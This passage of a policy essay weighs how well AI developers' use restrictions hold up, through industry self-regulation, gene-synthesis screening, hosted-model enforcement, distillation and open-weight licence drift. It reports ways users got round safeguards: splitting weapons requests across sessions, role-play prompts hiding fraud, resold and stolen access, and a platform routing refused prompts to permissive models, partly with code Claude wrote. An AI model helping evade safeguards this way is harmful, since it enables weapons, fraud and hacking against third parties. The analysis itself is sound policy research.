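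From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify them, but this had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress but did not hold it to any particular level of pollution, so a firm could pass without becoming cleaner.

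The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. Without a comparison with non-members, it is hard to tell how much of the 6% cut is due to the programme.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that made reactors safer, according to one detailed study. The Institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members faced less competition, and it could pass its findings to a federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concludes that effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation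 to discipline their members, and also need impartial checks. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that impartial checks alone may not be enough.

### Gene synthesis and the cost of checking customers

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to the one in AI. A customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus, so responsible companies compare each order with a database of known pathogens and check who is buying. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to run both checks. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

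Hardly anyone orders a dangerous virus, so members lose very little money on the orders they refuse. Their expense comes from checking everyone else's. Software flags some harmless orders, which a trained biologist then has to review while the customer waits. As DNA gets cheaper, screening becomes a larger part of the price. If it costs $5 an order, it adds 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 one. A competitor that skips screening can be cheaper and faster, even for scientists who have no wish to evade it. An AI developer has a similar handicap if its safeguards also slow down or refuse legitimate customers.

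An 80% market share also gives less protection than it seems to, because someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one willing supplier. Screening can fail too. In a test MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

The American government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the Biden White House published a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen. This raises R in the ten-firm game, because a company that stops screening loses a large group of customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, nevertheless endorsed the same purchasing requirement.

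A purchasing rule doesn't stop a private buyer from using a supplier that doesn't screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require providers to screen. Companies that sell in Europe would then no longer gain a cost advantage by not screening. Many companies that already pay to screen have supported compulsory rules for this reason.

### What AI companies did after signing

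The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House came with no penalties and no system for checking compliance. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept their commitments.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. The whole team settled the rest.

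The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it also had the least time.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the company scores it describes. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

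All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. All except Apple published a list of inappropriate uses. Firms in the chemical industry similarly did what was cheap or useful to them anyway. The commitment on use restrictions was among the best kept, but only because it just required companies to publish the restrictions.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because most of them didn't require disclosure and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Meta got a point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

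The first seven signatories scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early group's business better. If so, much of what the scores measure would have happened without the pledge. Unlike the studies of Responsible Care, this study didn't compare signatories with companies that stayed out, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

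### The 2026 accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the Trump White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord is voluntary, like its predecessor. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

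Outside auditors are the main addition, and in December the companies agreed to dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

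None of these deadlines concerns what customers may do with a model. An auditor might well examine the controls that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, and that would make some use restrictions more effective. But a company could meet every deadline and still drop a restriction or permit uses that its competitors forbid.

In the ten-firm game, audits raise the chance of exposing a signatory that cheats, but they don't affect the profits of firms outside the accord. Even among the six signatories, the value of audits depends on what the auditors measure. If they only confirm that a company follows its own internal standards, their job will be much like that of the chemical industry's auditors after 2005. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter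 requirements for auditors.

The government could strengthen the accord by making clear that legislation will follow if the companies fall short. The accord leaves room for later legislation, but the threat does not look strong at present. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

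### Rewriting the restriction

A company that finds its own restriction too burdensome can change the text instead of breaking it. OpenAI did this in January 2024 when it dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, a change that The Intercept noticed. The company kept its ban on developing weapons and on using its tools to harm people. It said it wanted broad principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

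Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old wording had clearly ruled out military work, while the new wording stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. OpenAI's later work suggests that the change mattered. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on counter-drone systems, which would have been hard to reconcile with the old wording. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies the month before.

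Google had also restricted military work, though less broadly than OpenAI. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

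In February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but outsiders can't check these general standards as easily as a flat refusal to build weapons. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

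There is only suggestive evidence that each company relaxed its restrictions because its competitors had. Google cited competition, but mainly between countries, and OpenAI did not cite rivals at all. Military interest in AI was also growing fast, so any firm would give up more by refusing military work, even if no other firm changed its policy.

In the simple ten-firm game, departures should slow down because each leaver shares the refused customers with more competitors. If R fell from 25 to 15, the group would shrink from seven firms to four and then hold. This assumes that membership is worth the same however many firms belong, which is doubtful for reputation. When most large AI companies refuse military work, the first to accept it can expect bad headlines and angry employees, while the fourth or fifth can point out that others already do it. If R drops to 5 once three firms have left,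 a member of the remaining four can earn 13.9 by leaving, and the whole group dissolves.

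## Hosted models: enforcement on the developer's servers and copying through them

A company that keeps its restriction still has to enforce it, which is easiest with a hosted model. In the leakage formula, enforcement raises b, the fraction of forbidden uses that signatories block. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users who evaded the company's controls, some for months.

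### From sign-up to ban

Enforcement begins with controlling who has an account. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. When it detects signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from such a country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Without these checks, a banned user could open a new account in minutes, though the checks don't show what a customer wants the model for. They often fail because a trade now supplies accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards, or access credentials stolen from legitimate companies.

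Developers can also screen requests automatically with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. It checks requests for forbidden content and can block them, and the developer can improve it after release. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (1 July 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier. The American government had imposed export controls on the model because of a technique for bypassing its safeguards, and the new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles unreported ones. Thinking Machines Lab can't make a similar repair to copies of Inkling that people have already downloaded.

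Some projects look harmless one request at a time, so human investigators need records they can read across many conversations. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, but it doesn't keep the conversations of business customers who have "zero data retention" agreements. The company is preparing a system that would automatically monitor records in the customer's own storage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that eligible customers can use the model without retention until that system is ready. At least one illicit reseller has used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic.

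Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes what investigators do after detection. They work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who it was. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share information with governments and other companies. OpenAI's 2024 description also included warnings and suspensions, which are more suitable for careless customers than for spies. Sharing information is the only step that can reduce L as well as raise b, because a rival developer may ban the same group and leave it with one fewer alternative.

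### One model under two sets of limits

Even better classifiers can't always separate legitimate requests from harmful ones, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask the same question. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that a classifier can't reliably tell such users apart in highly technical fields. The developer then has to refuse both or find out who is asking.

Anthropic's two newest top models combine these approaches. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

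When a Fable user's request triggers the safeguards, a less capable model usually answers instead. For most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Businesses that connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves. The fallback often gives honest users some help while limiting dishonest users to less than the best model could give.

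This arrangement began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the American government. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. If very few customers want help with an attack, most of those interruptions probably affected innocent users. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards to reduce such errors.

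Safeguards may now hinder ordinary users fairly little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A virologist would probably notice a bigger difference than this average gap.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also show how quickly a restricted ability can reach a cheaper model. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% without safeguards. Security teams now have to apply for the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 as well as those of Mythos.

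Vetting customers lets a developer refuse more strangers without losing as many legitimate customers. This eases the cost problem that DNA companies face when they screen orders. But it also makes a vetted customer's credentials more valuable to a thief. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an AI access key from a company's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

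### What Anthropic caught and what it missed

Anthropic's threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and copying of the models themselves. The company picked the most notable cases, so they don't represent typical misuse.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so they are a small and probably unusual subset of its bans. These attackers used AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

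The weapons cases show that enforcement can be incomplete and late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so it could keep using the toolkit after the ban.

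Screening individual requests achieved even less against a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps. The company told users that everyone on the apps was human, but in two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, so no single conversation revealed the fraud, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled. Anthropic stopped the operation by banning its accounts, but only after the operation had reached thousands of victims.

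Biology screening did better in the case of a researcher outside the United States who was planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the formula's terms, refused demand moved to a substitute with a low q, which happened to come from the same company. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and nobody can easily check its judgement.

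Investigators found these users in several ways. In one biology case, a classifier blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and staff still opened an investigation. Other cases came from internal searches for weapons work. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

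The chikungunya case also provides rare evidence of where refused requests go. The application had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

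For those scientists, leakage was more or less automatic, because the platform switched suppliers for them after a refusal. Some people who have to find another supplier themselves will give up. We can't estimate the leakage rate across the whole market from one platform, but software like this could raise it even among casual users.

Even a detailed threat report can't show what fraction of misuse the developer blocks. If Anthropic stops 100 operations, there may have been 110 in total or 10,000. The developer also can't track banned users on other companies' models unless those companies share what they know. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The law firm concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most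 capable attackers are doing.

Anthropic reports that only one of its cases, a copying campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This may be because those models' stronger safeguards work, but the report covers only about two months of Fable 5's use, since the model came out on 9 June and was unavailable for part of that month. The report would also omit any undetected misuse of Fable.

### Open models and resold access

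On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI models carry out the steps of an attack with little supervision. Their makers designed these frameworks for testing an organisation's defences with permission. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a hosted model's API, the connection through which software sends it requests, without the developer's permission.

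An attacker who turns to an open model after a hosted one refuses adds to leakage, while one who buys resold access to the hosted model lowers b, because the developer has failed to block the use. In the earlier example, signatories blocked 560 of the 700 uses they received. If resellers get 140 of those 560 through, b falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With 90% leakage, the restriction then prevents 42 uses a month instead of 56. The developer can try to prevent the other 14 by finding resellers, but it can do nothing about the open models.

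The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each route, or how many had first tried a hosted model and been refused, so its statement doesn't give us a value for L. It does show that substitutes are good enough for attackers to use against real organisations, which makes very low leakage for ordinary hacking hard to believe.

These attacks didn't need the best models. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Johnson reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Eric Loui, an analyst there, said many of them did well enough with older open models, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave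 very basic instructions, and the software found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. When targets are this weak, an old free model does about as much harm as a new hosted one, and q is close to 1. A restriction on the newest model should matter more for well-defended targets.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were also selling custom models, models with their safeguards defeated, and AI hacking services. Some resellers make additional money by saving their customers' conversations with Claude and selling them to companies training rival models.

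### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. The method is common and often legitimate. For example, a company may use its own large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

The answers most useful for training a student model include the teacher's reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The student can learn more from each step than from the result alone. Anthropic now shows users a summary of the reasoning instead, partly to make copying harder, but it says several companies have found ways to extract the original reasoning.

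The student learns from whatever its developer puts in the training data. If the data contains thousands of solved programming problems and no refusals, the student can become a better programmer without learning when to refuse. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that safeguards do not carry over to the copy. It also reports that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about either subject. If this is right, blocking dangerous questions won't be enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The finding comes from Anthropic's own research, and the company would benefit commercially if governments took distillation more seriously.

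In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's first large accusation, that three Chinese companies had violated its terms of service by making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Anthropic's September report gave larger numbers.

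| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, almost twelve times the February figure. Better detection may explain some of that increase, and the periods differ too much for a fair comparison between companies.

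The numbers are also a poor measure of how much ability anyone copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already extracted. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a single person for analysis, thinking the request was going to Moonshot's Kimi model. If Anthropic is right, someone could get around its rules without knowing they were using Claude.

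DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. After American agencies made more detailed allegations in a joint advisory on 8 September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026). MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's government called the claims unfounded, accused the United States of politicising a normal technical and commercial issue, and threatened to retaliate. The government thus denied that the copying happened as described, but its description of the issue as normal suggests that it would consider some copying acceptable.

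People also disagree about how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. The American government makes the strongest claims. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the government says DeepSeek trained its R1 model on distilled data, and that DeepSeek's claim to have used very little computing power was therefore false. The government also says that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, was more cautious, calling theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to MyInd's *Anthropic alleges a massive distillation scheme by Chinese AI firms using Claude*.

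Alperovitch's version fits the evidence better. Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training the same model again without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do. These companies also do their own research and train their models in other ways. Bessent's argument would be reasonable for a model that learned only from another model's answers, since it would probably stay somewhat behind that model. Anthropic also describes activity other than copying answers: Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study model designs, much as an ordinary software company might.

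Export controls offer little protection at present. Kevin Wolf, a former American export official, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". Developers therefore depend mostly on their terms of service and own defences. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

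Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of Fable's stronger safeguards. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This is another case of leakage, since Zhipu could still collect similar data from other models.

### How long a restriction on a new ability can last

When a hosted model gains a new ability, its developer can restrict that ability fairly effectively until an open-weight model has it too. Researchers can estimate this delay by giving both kinds of model the same test, finding the hosted model whose score the open one matches, and counting the months between their releases.

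In an independent safety evaluation described in Lawfare, evaluators compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then the leading hosted models. Kimi performed "competitively on structured cyber security tasks". Opus 4.5 had come out in late November and GPT-5.2 in mid-December, so Kimi was roughly six weeks to two months behind on those tasks. It was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the lag there must have been longer, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

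The two-month gap is a rough estimate for one kind of task at the start of 2026, and it may have changed considerably since. "Competitive" may also mean slightly worse, in which case the true gap was longer even on structured tasks. Release dates show only when the public could use each model, and a developer may have had the ability months earlier.

If the estimate is about right, a restriction on a new ability doesn't delay access to it for very long. In the earlier example, the restriction would prevent 1,120 uses instead of 3,360 if the perfect substitute arrived after two months instead of six. There may already be no useful delay for simple attacks on badly protected systems, because old open models are good enough, but the delay may be long enough to matter a good deal for finding new flaws in well-protected software.

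Limiting access to a model may also slow copying. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offered to the general public. But Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so a company that copies Fable's general reasoning may get much of the benefit without access to Mythos. Fable's safeguards would mainly keep that company from collecting specialised examples in biology and hacking.

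Defenders can also use the delay. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to cyberdefenders first, so they had a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Two months may be enough for a software company to fix a serious flaw and release an update. But the delay won't help organisations that leave known weaknesses open when repairs are available, as many of those in the NCSC's warning had done.

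## Licences on open weights: whether the terms reach derivatives

A developer that has published its weights can't use bans or classifiers to control the copies people have downloaded. Apart from any refusals the model learned in training, the developer's use restrictions depend on the licence. Its terms may have to be passed on several times before they reach a user, because many people use a fine-tuned or compressed version that somebody else uploaded, or an application built on one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, in a family tree five generations deep.

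### From base model to application

Google's licence for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, requires anyone who shares the model to give "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives" a copy of the agreement, which forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven behavioural-use licences and found that all require people to pass on the original restrictions. Copyleft licences, used for some open-source software, similarly let people share modified versions of a program only under the same terms.

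Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Gemma to write better romantic dialogue and uploads the result under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits any use. A company then builds a sexual chatbot on it. The hobbyist has broken Google's terms by leaving out a copy of them. The company is doing something Google forbids, but the only licence it has seen allows it. Anyone who makes a further derivative will probably copy the Apache label too, so one careless upload can remove the restriction from a whole line of derivatives. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that a use-limited licence followed by an ordinary one creates "severe legal uncertainty" about what later users may do.

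A developer's own usage policy can also conflict with its licence. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also publishes a usage policy that restricts their use. Neither the licences nor the models' documentation pages mention the policy. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, doesn't require users to accept anything, and lists every condition for redistribution. They conclude that it leaves no room for a separate list of forbidden uses.

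### Whom the developer can sue

In the Gemma example, the hobbyist agreed to Google's terms and the chatbot company didn't, so Google could sue the hobbyist for not passing on the agreement but would have no contract claim against the company. Copyright applies even to people who haven't agreed to any terms, so if Google owns a copyright in Gemma's weights, the company needs Google's permission to copy them, which Google gives only on its own terms. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in 2008. Google's power over later users therefore depends largely on whether copyright protects weights.

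Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and no human chooses the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers pick the data and the training method, and a largely automated process does the rest. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

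Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though programmers rarely write it directly. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights aren't. A developer might instead claim its training data as a protected compilation, but most developers gathered that data from other people's websites, and collecting everything available takes little creativity. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

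If copyright does not protect the weights, the developer has to rely on contract. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official page, which probably creates a contract with them. It has no such agreement with people who get Llama from someone who re-uploaded it without the terms. Even if the developer sues someone who did agree, it may struggle to prove how much money the breach cost it.

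Federal copyright law may also block the contract claim, because it overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract law in the United States is mostly state law. Courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a take-it-or-leave-it software licence because it bound only the two parties. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court thought it was trying to control copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected similar claims by the social network X against a company that had copied public posts.

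Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to fare better than bans on training competing models. A court may see a ban on writing malicious code as a matter of public safety, separate from copying. Thinking Machines Lab's rule against malicious code is therefore probably one of the easier AI terms to defend. The clause requiring people to pass the terms on may be harder to defend, since it regulates the distribution of copies, which copyright law covers.

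Thinking Machines Lab can change its policy at any time and treats continued use as acceptance of the new version. But someone who runs a saved copy of an Inkling derivative may never look at the policy again, and a court could easily doubt that they had agreed to the change.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to test these questions in court. Many of them gathered training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. A developer that won a lawsuit over its own terms could strengthen those websites' claims against it, while a loss would show publicly that its terms were unenforceable.

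As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence that people were breaking them. In 2023, Meta took the milder step of sending takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. A website can also remove a model voluntarily, as Hugging Face has done on licence grounds.

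In 2026 Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on copyright in weights. The nearest rulings concern other questions. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that an American court let programmers sue the makers of AI code generators for breach of contract over the programmers' open-source licences. This is mildly encouraging for licensors, but the programmers had written that code themselves, so the ruling is of little help on weights. A German court held that OpenAI infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, according to eWEEK's *German Court Ruling Could Change AI's Tune*. So weights may contain protected work, but the rights in that case belonged to the songwriters, not OpenAI.

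### The case for behavioural-use licences

Some arguments for behavioural-use licences don't depend on winning lawsuits. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments regulate slowly and that licences can fill the gap in the meantime. Developers also know the weaknesses of their own models. A translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for a holiday but dangerous for medical records, and a licence can make this distinction more easily than a general law. Licences also give researchers who worry about misuse an option between releasing a model without limits and not releasing it at all. The four developers the team interviewed had all felt torn between openness and concern about misuse, but they weren't a neutral sample because all four had already chosen such licences.

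Some businesses probably pay attention to the terms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, recommends checking the licensing history of any modified model before using it. An identifiable company with assets has reason to be careful even if the developer's legal case is weak, because a lawsuit is expensive to defend. An anonymous person who wants to write malware has much less to fear. The licence is therefore likely to work best on the people who were least likely to do serious harm, although companies can also do harm, for example by using a model to screen job applicants unfairly.

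Henderson and Lemley don't object to the aim of these restrictions, but they would like legislators to forbid the harmful uses directly, which would bind people whether or not they had seen a licence. They also worry that companies use the same terms to suppress competition and research. The open-source movement has a different objection. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, doesn't accept licences that discriminate between fields of use, so a developer that adds such a restriction can't call the result open source under that definition.

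Much of this disagreement depends on how many people obey a licence that nobody enforces. Neither side knows, and McDuff and colleagues warned in 2025 that cynicism about the licences might grow without better tools for tracking adherence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits these licences with advancing public-interest requirements by prohibiting harmful applications. That describes their purpose fairly, but it isn't evidence that the prohibitions work.

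### How often the terms disappear

Researchers have measured licence drift, the loss or replacement of terms as people build derivatives and applications from a model. Laufer and colleagues collected records for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and identified each model's parent and licence from the labels that uploaders attach. The licence had changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child pairs.

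Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes from one licence to another, placing licences near the top if they tended to be replaced by others. About 84% of the changes followed this order. Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licences, which restrict use, took seven of the first eight places. The most common replacements for the Gemma licence were Apache 2.0 and MIT, open-source licences that don't restrict use.

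The 15% rate covers every kind of licence, including permissive ones that people have little reason to change, so restrictive terms may well disappear more often. Even if a restriction has an 85% chance of surviving each link, its chance of surviving three is about 61%.

Some of these changes may be innocent. DeepSeek made several smaller models by distilling its own model into other companies' open models. Chae and colleagues note that these are subject to both the MIT licence and the original base model's terms. Laufer and colleagues' data allows only one licence per model, so a model with two sets of terms can look as if it has lost one.

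In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models to the applications that use them. They gathered records for 1.6 million models but traced only the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. They searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software, for Python files that named one of these models, then analysed each file's structure to confirm that the program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This gave them about 136,000 software projects, and they used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each.

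Licences written for machine learning, which often limit use, carried over in only 0.4% of the links from a model to a project. Non-commercial licences carried over in 6.7% and copyleft licences in 25.3%. By the researchers' rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links broke the model's terms. In 85% of those cases, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one.

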